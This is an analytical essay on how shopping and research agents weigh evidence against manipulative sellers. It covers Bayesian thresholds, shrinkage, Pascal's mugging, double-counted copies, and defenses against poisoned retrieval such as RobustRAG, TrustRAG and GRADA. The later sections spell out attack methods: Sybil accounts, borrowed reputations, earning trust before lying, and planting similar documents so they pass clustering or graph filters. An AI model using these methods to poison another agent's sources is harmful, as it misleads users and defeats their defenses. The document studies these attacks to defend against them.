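The agent gains from the bar because the seller responds by designing a better test. The bar doesn't help when nobody redesigns the evidence to meet it. For example, the agent's belief is 0.63 after the honest reviewer's favorable verdict, so a bar of 0.8 makes it ignore a useful review.

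An agent with a bar of 0.5 and a mistaken prior of about 0.097 would also need a ratio of 9.33, so it would buy the same devices. But it would tell its user that a device that passed has a 50% chance of being sound, when the correct figure is 80%.

### The same bar against lies

The second column of the table also gives the largest share of liars the agent tolerates when it reads ordinary pages. If the share of liars is a, the agent's belief after reading "sound" is again 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7a), which reaches 0.8 only if a is at most 3/28, or about 0.11.

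If the share of liars is 0.2, the agent's belief after reading "sound" is 0.68. With a bar of 0.8, it declines every device and is right 70% of the time, compared with 86% if it bought on "sound". The bar brings no improvement in return, because liars can't offer a better message than "sound" and no single liar controls how many others there are.

Raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.8 gains the agent 22.5 points against sellers who must use a real test, but loses it 16 points against pages of which 20% come from liars. If the agent had to use one bar for both, it should raise it only if it meets real tests more than about 42% of the time. It would do better with a bar of 0.8 for published tests and 0.5 for other pages, but it would then have to check that each test is real, because liars will present their pages as published tests.

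Many reports fall between a real test and a claim the seller can simply make up. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. Suppose the seller can turn any result into a pass 20% of the time, and the agent knows this. With a bar of 0.5, the seller has to make up for its influence with a stricter test, one that passes 29% of defective devices instead of 43%. After the seller's influence, about 43% of defective devices still pass, so the agent is no better or worse off. In other cases, the paper shows, more influence for the sender can leave the receiver better off. It can also make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. With a bar of 0.8, this happens once the seller's influence exceeds 11%, because then even a perfect test can't get the agent to buy.

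A high bar does give some protection to an agent that misjudges the seller. Suppose the seller secretly reruns its test on devices that fail, and the agent doesn't suspect it. With a bar of 0.5, a second run is enough to harm the agent, but with a bar of 0.8, the agent is still right 86% of the time after two runs and falls below 70% only after five. If the agent does suspect secret tests, being able to run them can hurt the seller. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) find conditions under which this ability leaves a sender worse off than if it could commit not to run them. One condition is that the receiver knows little about how many extra tests the sender can run.

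### Sticking to the bar

The agent will have a reason to break its own rule. If the seller offers a test that passes 20% of defective devices, a pass raises the agent's belief that the device works to 0.68, so buying is more likely to be right than declining. A seller who expects the agent to break the rule will go back to the test that passes 43% of defective devices.

People sometimes resist persuasion by arranging to be penalized if they give in. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) gives the example of a regulator who publicly promises to end a tax break before meeting the industry's lobbyists, and who loses credibility if she breaks the promise. In the device example, a penalty of 0.6 on every purchase raises the agent's bar for buying to 0.8. The agent is then right 92.5% of the time, but it incurs the penalty 37.5% of the time, which lowers its average payoff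 by 0.225 and brings it back to exactly 0.70. Tsakas and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty always cancels its own benefit.

A random penalty works better. Suppose that after the seller chooses its test, a coin toss decides whether a purchase carries a penalty of 1. With the penalty, the agent buys only if it is certain that the device is sound. The seller's usual test now sells only when there is no penalty, so on average it sells 30 devices in 100 instead of 60. A perfect test also sells 30, because the agent buys every sound device with or without the penalty. If the penalty is slightly more likely than not, the seller prefers the perfect test. The agent is then always right and incurs the penalty on about half its purchases, so its average payoff is about 0.85.

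A software agent may not need a penalty. If its operator fixes the bar in code, the agent can't lower it and keeps the whole gain. Sellers who test their listings on a copy of the agent will discover the bar, which in this case helps the user.

The best bar also depends on how much evidence costs the seller. Suppose a test costs £40 per device and a sale is worth £100. At a bar of 0.8, the seller expects £37.50 in sales per device tested, so it doesn't test. The agent then declines everything and is right 70% of the time. At a bar of 0.75, expected sales just cover the cost, so the seller tests and the agent is right 90% of the time.

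*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies this problem for drug companies and regulators. A company pays for research and can stop at any point, and a high approval standard makes it give up sooner. If research is free and delay doesn't matter, a regulator that can commit to a standard obtains full information and makes no errors. When research is costly, a regulator interested only in patients should commit to a standard below the one it would apply if it could keep asking for more evidence. Without a commitment, it asks for too much evidence because the company pays for it, and this leads companies to abandon good drugs. An agent that keeps asking for one more certificate could likewise make sellers of good products give up.

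### When commitment adds nothing

Binding the agent to a rule in advance gains nothing against many sellers who select from true facts. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) considers a speaker who wants a request accepted and can show only a limited amount of genuine evidence. Its main example has five facts, and can be adapted to a device that five laboratories have judged. Each verdict is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the user wants the device only if at least three are favorable, but the listing has room for only two.

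An agent that buys on any two favorable verdicts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where the device has exactly two. It does better if it divides the laboratories into a group of three and a group of two, and buys only when both verdicts come from the same group. A device with three favorable verdicts must have two in the same group, so the agent never misses a good one. It is wrong only in the 4 cases where the device has exactly two favorable verdicts and both come from one group, and no rule does better.

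Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, when the listener can only accept or reject, the listener's best rule is always one it would still be willing to follow after hearing the speaker's evidence. So the agent doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. It may still need to announce the rule, because the looser rule is also stable once sellers expect it.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) extends this to decisions about how much to pay. In its example, a dean wants to pay each professor what the professor is worth. Half the professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average, a quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter can prove that they are worth 30. If the dean doesn't commit to a pay policy in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, and everyone who shows nothing gets 50. The dean can't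 improve on this by committing to a policy, because professors would reveal bad evidence only if the policy paid them at least as much as those who show nothing, even though they are worth only 30.

The result requires that every sender wants a higher reward and that the receiver's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as the reward increases. The second condition fails in an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's paper. Suppose 40% of users need a large storage plan and 60% need a small one. If a user needs a small plan, the provider has a usage log that proves it, which it can show or hide. The provider has no way to prove that a user needs a large plan. The right plan is worth 1 to the user, the wrong plan −1 and no plan 0, while the provider prefers selling a large plan to a small one and a small one to none. For a user who needs a large plan, the payoff goes from 0 with no plan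 to −1 with a small plan and 1 with a large one, so it falls before it rises.

The agent's best rule is to buy the small plan if it sees a log and nothing if it doesn't. The provider then shows every log it has, and the agent averages 0.6. But when no log appears, the agent can infer that the user needs a large plan, so it would do better to break the rule and buy one. If it can't commit to the rule in advance, it averages only 0.2.

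### Shrinking large claims

Lower priors and higher bars treat a modest claim and an extravagant one alike unless the agent also takes their size into account. Shrinkage does this by combining each claim with a prior estimate:

weight on the claim = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (claim − prior mean)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the formula assumes that the true values and the errors are both normally distributed. Suppose devices have an average quality score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and a page lists one of them at 90. If the page's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the weight is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 82. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted score is 70, and at 20 it is 58.

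Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for this in a 2011 post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He was arguing with donors who ranked charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar did. They reasoned that a rough estimate was still the best guess if it was as likely to be too low as too high. That reasoning is subject to the optimizer's curse, and he proposed the same remedy as Smith and Winkler.

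Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. That rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

The hard part is choosing the prior. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or a hundred, and Karnofsky recalled that an earlier change to the number had dramatically reshuffled its rankings. A charity's prior could be based on similar charities, all health charities or all charities. One reader, David Barry, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described the top 5% of charities of that kind. A typical one would then spend about $4,500 per life if most differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor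 of up to 10,000, but $260 if they differed by a factor of up to 10. An agent faces the same choice when it evaluates a product unlike any it knows.

### Pascal's mugging

The extreme case for shrinkage is a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile. An agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes is vulnerable to the same trick, and an attacker can put any promise or threat on a web page.

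Giving the claim a fixed discount doesn't help. If the agent assumes a 99.99% chance that a claim of size X is nonsense, it still values the claim at 0.0001X, which grows without limit. Karnofsky instead supposed that the values of one's actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in a wild claim is as large as the claim itself. The weight on the claim is then 1 ÷ (1 + X²), so its adjusted value is

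X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Above 1, the mugger does worse by making a larger claim.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but rejected a normal prior for cases like the mugger's. The choice of prior matters because a normal distribution makes very large values almost impossible. If the probability that a claim of size X is true falls only in proportion to 1/X, the claim's expected value stays the same as X grows. If the probability falls more slowly, the expected value grows with X, and the mugger can succeed by promising more.

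A limit on utility is a simpler protection. In the device example, every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, so a possibility with probability 0.0001 can't change the value of buying by more than 0.0001. An agent that rates products from 0 to 10 has a similar limit, as long as the scale also covers the harms it reads about. But an agent with such a limit also ignores small chances of real disasters.

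### When the attacker controls the error

Shrinkage corrects for honest mistakes. The formula assumes that errors are random, average out to zero, and have a spread the agent knows. An attacker can choose both the error and how reliable the claim appears.

The mugger's claim of 100 was worth only 0.01 because the agent assumed the claim's error was also 100. If the mugger's documents convince the agent that the error is only 1, the same claim is worth 50. An exact figure, a large sample or a named laboratory can make an estimate look more reliable, and all are easy to invent.

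Review counts have the same weakness. Under BeerAdvocate's rule, a new restaurant that posts 35 fake five-star reviews overtakes the one with 200 genuine reviews. In the device example, if a single review has an error of 20, one claim of 90 yields an adjusted score of 58. The average of sixteen independent reviews would have an error of 5, so the same claim would yield 82. If one person wrote all sixteen, they share the same error, and the correct score is still 58. Karnofsky advised giving more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, which is good advice when sources are honest, but an attacker can write pages that look unrelated.

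A seller with a bad product can also profit from looking unreliable. Karnofsky objected to taking estimates literally partly because it gives charities a reason to be secretive. Shrinkage removes that reason for better-than-average charities but gives worse-than-average ones a reason to hide information. If a device deserves a score of 40, a precise page with an error of 5 leaves it at 42, a vague page with an error of 20 leaves it at 48, and no page leaves it at the agent's prior of 50. To prevent this, the agent has to lower its prior for sellers who could have provided good evidence and didn't.

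### Can models tell new concepts from invented ones?

An agent that distrusted anything unfamiliar would be protected from the invented-ingredient attack, but it would also ignore real ingredients and laws that appeared after its training ended. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* tests whether models can tell made-up facts from real ones that are new to them.

The researchers collected 25 real concepts from each of three age groups in four fields: supplement ingredients, cosmetic ingredients, employment law and housing law. The oldest group had been public for decades. The middle group first became public in 2023, and the newest between February 1 and September 22, 2026, after the last known training cutoff of any model tested. Eight models scored how real each concept seemed from its name alone, and the researchers compared these scores with those for their invented concepts. The results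 are AUC values, the probability that a randomly chosen real concept scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Real concepts | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Public for decades | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| First public in 2023 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| First public since February 2026 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the newest concepts, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest. Opus reached 0.82 in employment law, the easiest field.

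The fall between the first two rows reflects fame as well as age, because the old concepts were famous ones such as creatine and retinol, while the two later groups contained only obscure concepts without a Wikipedia article. The fall between the last two rows is better evidence about newness, because the researchers matched those groups for obscurity and naming style.

A score with an AUC of 0.7 is a poor filter. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 80% of invented concepts also rejects about 54% of real new ones. An invented concept is then only about 1.5 times as likely to be rejected as a real one. If 10% of the unfamiliar concepts an agent meets are invented, only about 14% of those it rejects will be invented.

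The models' apparent skill at spotting fakes may partly reflect suspicion of anything unfamiliar. When the researchers asked whether an invented concept was real, without supplying the planted text, most models called it fake in 62% to 95% of trials. A model that called every unfamiliar name fake would do even better on that question, but it would be wrong about every new law. Reading the planted text made most models better at identifying the fake concept, but it made three of the weaker ones worse. After reading it, Grok 4.1 Fast failed to identify the fake in 68% of trials.

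The researchers conclude that distrusting every unfamiliar concept isn't feasible. Their test supports this for judgments based on a concept's name alone. An agent that can search can check other evidence, such as whether a legislature's own site lists a law.

Even a correct agent would heed many false warnings. In the invented-ingredient example, the stakes are half a point of quality against a harm of 10 points. With those stakes, an agent that can't tell true warnings from false ones should heed them all as long as more than 1 in 21 is true. An attacker could therefore publish almost 20 invented warnings for every real one before a correct agent would start to ignore warnings.

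## Does weighting sources protect an agent?

An agent that can't tell an invented warning from a real one by its wording can still check who published it. A careful shopper trusts a testing laboratory more than an anonymous comment, and an agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how much weight to give each source. To do this, it has to know how accurate each source is and which sources are independent of each other, and attackers can interfere with both.

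### How much should one report count?

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio of report 1) + log(likelihood ratio of report 2) + …

Each term after the prior is the weight of one source's report. The sum is correct if the sources err independently, so that one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose a source is right with probability r, whether the device is sound or defective. When it calls a device sound, the likelihood ratio is r ÷ (1 − r), so

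weight = log(r ÷ (1 − r))

A "defective" report subtracts the same amount. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| How often the source is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The prior of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85. One "sound" report from a source that is right 70% of the time raises the log-odds to zero, which is a probability of 0.5. If two such sources report that the device is sound and a 90% source reports that it is defective, the log-odds are −1.35, or a probability of 0.21. The agent should decline to buy, even though two of the three reports say the device is sound.

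### Five copies are one report

Suppose an agent starts at log-odds of −0.85 that a device is sound, and five independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all call it sound. The log-odds become −0.85 + 5 × 0.85 = 3.39, a probability of 0.97. But if one author wrote all five pages, the last four would repeat the first whether or not the device is sound, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and their weight is zero. The first page raises the agent's belief to 0.5, and the other four should leave it there. An agent that counts all five as independent will tell its user it is 97% sure the device is sound, when half of such devices are defective.

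Copied reports can make an agent's decisions worse even when nobody lies. One "sound" report from a source that is right 60% of the time raises the agent's belief only to 0.39, so it should decline. If it counts three reprints of that report as three sources, its belief rises to 0.59 and it buys. Its decisions are then right 60% of the time, compared with 70% if it had read nothing.

Usually the agent can't be sure whether a page is a copy. Suppose a second page has a 50% chance of copying the first and is otherwise an independent source that is right 70% of the time. If the two agree, the second page's likelihood ratio is

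(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 1.31

instead of 2.33, which cuts its weight by more than two thirds. If they disagree, the second page can't be a copy, so it keeps its full weight. An agent that allows for copying should therefore give more weight to a page that disagrees than to one that agrees.

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) ran a text-matching program on 200,000 English articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher because their sample left out most of the collection, including many of the copies. In the 150 matched pairs they labeled, the most common reasons for the match were a shared news agency story (52 pairs) and a shared owner (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches.

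### Do models notice copies?

Metales and colleagues then showed four models false claims about invented people, with one or more news reports stating each claim, and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the lies:

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, labeled as reprints of one story |
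|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, and Llama did so only when the outlets had different names. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could have little further effect. With copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but it accepted the claim every time when given three differently worded reports.

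Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the label. Its acceptance rate fell to zero for both true and false claims. It should have fallen only to about 64%, because three reprints of one story still count as one report.

These models are from 2024 and 2025. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers give exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages. The two studies suggest that better models notice identical text but not the same story reworded. Noticing may not be enough, since *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites work in which models recognized signs of a report's origin but didn't use them.

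A developer can instead remove copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues' text matcher caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. They added a second test, which measures what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report are missing from an earlier one. A low share suggests a copy. This test caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When phi4 also added invented details, the test caught 74%. It caught only 17% of cases where two outlets had written their own articles from the same source.

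When both tests ran on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 saw only one report from each group of copies. Its acceptance of lies, previously between 57% and 67%, fell to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of truths fell by 2.4 percentage points.

Counting groups of copies worked badly. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim reported by two separate groups let in 57% of the lies that had ten copies. The matcher misses 8% of copies, and a missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies, the probability of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An attacker can raise that probability by posting more copies.

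### Which sources do models trust?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, product or place. Each table named an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

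Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media, the models' answers shifted toward social media by an average of 34 percentage points if the two tables named different accounts, and by 30 if they named the same account. The shift was only 6 points when a single table named both accounts. The models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Correct weights would depend more on the number of sources, because a second copy could be independent evidence only if it came from a different account.

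Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and prompted it to consider its sources. When a government table competed with an unattributed one, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. All the tests were multiple-choice and didn't let the models reason before answering, so an agent that does might do better.

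An agent that consistently prefers government agencies can still give them too much weight, because an agency may know less about a particular device than a customer who owns one.

### How attackers respond to weights

An attacker can gain influence by creating many identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose unknown accounts are right 55% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.20. Five fake accounts together add just over 1, enough to raise the agent's belief from 0.3 to above 0.5. The agent can prevent this by giving a single shared weight to all the accounts it can't tell apart, but it also loses most of what honest newcomers could tell it. Dropping user-written pages altogether is equivalent to setting that shared weight to zero.

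Attackers can also borrow someone else's reputation. Suppose a laboratory is right 90% of the time, so that a favorable verdict from it has a likelihood ratio of 9. If a fifth of the pages that quote a verdict from the laboratory are forgeries that always say "sound", the ratio for such a page is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 3.3

and the weight falls by almost half. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a claimed source changes how much a model trusts a message even when nothing confirms the claim. Famous names don't always help, though. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the lies, down from 90% with unknown outlets. It may have found identical text from three rivals suspicious.

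Lu and colleagues' planted documents cited outside authorities. An agent should weight a page like this according to who published it, unless the agent finds the same statement on the authorities' own sites.

A slower attack is to earn trust first and spend it later. Suppose the agent begins by treating every level of accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a new reviewer. After n correct reports and k wrong ones, the reviewer's next report has a likelihood ratio of

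(n + 1) ÷ (k + 1)

An attacker who writes 20 honest reviews reaches a ratio of 21, then starts praising defective devices. Even if the agent discovers each lie immediately, the ratio falls only to 10.5, then 7, and so on. Nine lies succeed before it drops below 7/3, because the agent treats each one as an honest mistake by a good reviewer. If the agent counts only the last ten reports, three lies succeed.

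The attacker can also build a record of honesty on cheap cables, then use it to mislead the agent about an expensive laptop. That record is weak evidence of honesty about large purchases, where lying is more profitable.

Weighting sources by reputation works only if somebody discovers the lies, which a shopping agent seldom does. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built a tool that traces a wrong answer reported by a user to the documents that probably caused it. The tool scores documents by how well they match the question and how strongly they push the model toward that answer. An operator could use the results to lower a source's weight, but only after a user has noticed a wrong answer.

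### When a less trustworthy source helps

Preferring sources that interested parties interfere with less may not always help an agent. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a sender can sometimes influence a report, and the receiver can gain from more interference.

A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm's profit depends on its choice:

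| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes a large investment if it thinks the probability that the economy is good is at least 3/4, none if it thinks the probability is below 1/4, and a small one in between. The leader designs a report, which the central bank publishes. With probability x, the bank follows the design. Otherwise, the leader learns the state of the economy and chooses the message, and the firm can't tell when this has happened.

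If the bank is always independent (x = 1), the leader does best by reporting "good" for three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. The firm then believes the economy is good with probability 3/4 or 1/4, just enough to justify a large or a small investment. The average investment is 1.5. The firm earns an average of 1/4, the same as if it had ignored the report and always made a small investment.

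If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, that report no longer works, because the leader would send "good" at every opportunity and the firm would discount the message and invest less. The leader's best choice is to design a fully truthful report. The firm then always receives "good" when the economy is good. When the economy is bad, it receives "good" only if the leader interferes, which happens a third of the time. After "good", the firm's belief is again 3/4 and it makes a large investment. The average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's average profit rises to 1/3.

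The "good" message has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both cases. The firm gains because the "bad" message, which used to lower its belief to 1/4, now proves that the economy is bad. An agent that ranked the two banks by how often someone interferes with them would choose the one that is worse for its user.

The same numbers apply to an agent choosing between an annual contract, a one-month trial and no purchase. But if x falls below 2/3, even a truthful design can't justify a large investment, so the leader reveals nothing and the firm earns 1/4 again. The benefit also depends on the option of a small investment. In the device example, where the agent can only buy or decline and its threshold is 0.5, some interference with the test left the agent no better off. The firm also knows x, whereas an agent reading a web page rarely does.

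### Answering from each document separately

Some defenses avoid estimating the accuracy of individual sources. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limit how much any one document can do. Their method, RobustRAG, has three steps:

1. The system retrieves, say, ten documents.
2. The model answers the question from each document separately, or says that it doesn't know.
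3. The system combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the most common answer wins. For an open question, the system counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without seeing the documents.

Suppose an attacker inserts m documents into the top ten for a multiple-choice question. These push out the m lowest-ranked documents, leaving 10 − m of the originals. If the most common answer among those leads the next one by more than m votes, the planted documents can't change the result, whatever they contain.

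Suppose the attacker plants two of the ten documents. Of the other eight, five lead to "defective", two to "sound" and one to no answer. The result is safe because "defective" leads by three votes and the two planted documents can raise "sound" only to four. If the attacker plants a third document and pushes out the one with no answer, it can force a 5–5 tie, and the guarantee fails. Even if all the original documents agree, the guarantee covers at most four planted documents out of ten.

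The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Xiang and colleagues therefore measured how often the system's answer was correct and could not be overturned by one planted document in ten. With two 7-billion-parameter models, this held for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer ones. Real attacks with one planted document succeeded up to 97% of the time without the defense and at most 15% with it. With the defense, answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

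An attacker needs only a few pages to defeat this method in a data void. If three planted pages say that an invented ingredient is harmful and the seven genuine pages don't mention it, those seven yield no answer and the attacker wins by three votes to none. The keyword version has the same weakness. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if a fifth was more than three. When only three documents yield an answer, a fifth is less than one, so a keyword from a single page is kept.

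The guarantee is also based on the number of documents rather than the number of authors, so one person with six pages can outvote four independent reviewers. Answering from each document alone works badly for questions that require combining facts from several. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version with a strict majority rule on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, but the system answered 5% of the questions correctly.

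### Judging documents by their resemblance

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for planted documents that resemble each other. The first stage converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts the documents into two clusters. If one cluster is suspiciously tight and its documents share much of their wording, the system drops it. In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and discards any documents that conflict with it. The model then answers from either that information or the remaining documents, whichever it rates as more reliable.

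The first stage can stop an attacker who plants several similar documents. Bin Munir and colleagues tested TrustRAG against five planted documents per question, but left out the check that uses the model's own knowledge. Without a defense, the attack succeeded between 64% and 87% of the time. With this version of TrustRAG, its success rate fell to 2% on Natural Questions, 11% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO.

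A single planted document has no near-duplicate, so the first stage passes it to the second. When Zhou and colleagues tested this case on HotpotQA with Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, 54% with the first stage and 13% with both. The second stage depends on what the model already knows, so it helps little with a product released last week or a made-up ingredient.

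GRADA, by Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, makes the opposite assumption, that a planted document resembles the question but not the honest documents. It links every pair of documents with a strength of

similarity to each other − penalty × (sum of their similarities to the question)

or zero if that is negative. Each document starts with the same score and repeatedly passes most of it to its neighbors in proportion to the strength of the links, much as Google's PageRank did with web pages. The system then keeps the five highest-scoring documents out of ten.

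Weighting sources can exclude a single planted document but fail when an attacker plants several similar ones. Suppose one of ten documents is planted, and the nine honest ones have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.1 to the planted one. With no penalty for repeating the question, each honest document scores 0.107 and the planted one scores 0.035, so it misses the top five. Now suppose the attacker plants four of the ten documents, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Each planted document scores 0.105 and each honest one 0.097, so all four planted documents make the top five. The penalty would lower their scores if they repeated the question, but an attacker can reword them to avoid it.

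Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA needs planted documents to be a minority and becomes less robust as their number grows. They tested it with a single planted document. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the best version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA. It also cut accuracy on HotpotQA from 64% to 50% when there were no planted documents.

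TrustRAG's first stage is therefore strong where GRADA is weak, and vice versa. An attacker could try to get past both with a few pages that each resemble the honest ones. Yang and colleagues point out that true but one-sided documents may pass both kinds of filter, so their method balances positions instead.

Agreement between documents is ambiguous in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, built a detector that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across the retrieved documents. At one setting, it caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six models tested. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean questions and on 39% of those where several honest documents supported the same correct answer. The 39% comes from only 17 questions, but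 any detector that relies only on agreement will have this problem, because honest documents that report the same fact also agree.

Attack success rates can also make a defense look better than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defense. The defenses stopped some attacks, but the defended systems also gave the attacker's answer to some questions where the undefended system hadn't. Which defense ranked highest depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

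A developer also can't solve the problem by having several models judge the evidence. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that any defense based only on the surface of a text depends on material the attacker controls. Better evidence of independence would come from outside the text, such as who owns each site, how long it has existed, and whether the reviewer bought the device or received it from the seller. An attacker can fake these too, but that is harder than rewording a page. If the agent then assigns one weight per owner instead of one per page, the author of the five copies has to set up five convincing owners to move the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.97.

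## Does checking claims protect an agent?

Finding out who owns a site or whether a reviewer bought the device takes extra searches. Doing this for every claim would make an agent slow and expensive, so it has to choose which claims to check and what to check them against.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a perfect check reveals whether the device is sound. Without it, an agent whose belief is p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. With the check it is always right, so

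value of a perfect check = the smaller of p and 1 − p

A check is worth 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.3 at the prior of 0.3, and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Checks are most useful near the threshold for buying because they are most likely to change the decision there. If a check costs the equivalent of 0.2, the agent should make it only when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Higher stakes widen this range, to between 0.02 and 0.98 for a purchase that matters ten times as much.

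An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one. If a check is right with probability r, the agent should follow it only when p is between 1 − r and r. Schlichtkrull notes that in results from 2024, leading automated fact-checking systems verified 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. A check that is right 65% of the time is worth 0.15 when p is 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 it is worth nothing, because the agent would still decline after a favorable result, which would raise its belief only to 0.44.

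The agent has to decide what to check using beliefs that an attacker may already have distorted. Five copies of one page can leave a careless agent 97% sure that a device is sound when it should be 50% sure. That agent would value a check at 0.03, although the check is worth 0.5. So an agent that believes too easily also skips the checks it needs most. A developer can reduce this problem by making the agent check some claims at random, however sure it is.

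### An unused check can still help

The option to check can help an agent even if the agent never checks. Suppose the seller must run a real test and publish the result, and the agent can then pay 0.2 for a perfect check. If a pass leaves the agent's belief that the device is sound between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent checks and buys only if the device is sound. To sell any defective devices, the seller must raise that belief to 0.8, so it offers the same strict test as it would to an agent committed to buying only when its belief is at least 0.8. The agent is then right 92.5% of the time without checking any devices.

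This agent, unlike one with a fixed threshold, has no reason to break its own rule, because it does better by checking than by buying without checking whenever its belief is between 0.5 and 0.8.

### When does the threat of a check stop lies?

Checks can also discourage lying. A seller has no reason to lie if

chance of a check × penalty > gain from the lie

If a lie earns the seller £100 and the penalty is £400, agents must check more than 25% of claims to make lying unprofitable. If a seller caught lying also loses the sale, checking just over 20% is enough.

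This threat is hard to maintain. Once sellers stop lying, checks find nothing, so an agent that decides case by case stops checking. If a check costs 0.2, about 11% of sellers with defective devices end up lying, and the agent ends up checking a fifth of the claims that a device is sound. Raising the penalty to £900 would not reduce the lies, because the agent would respond by checking half as often.

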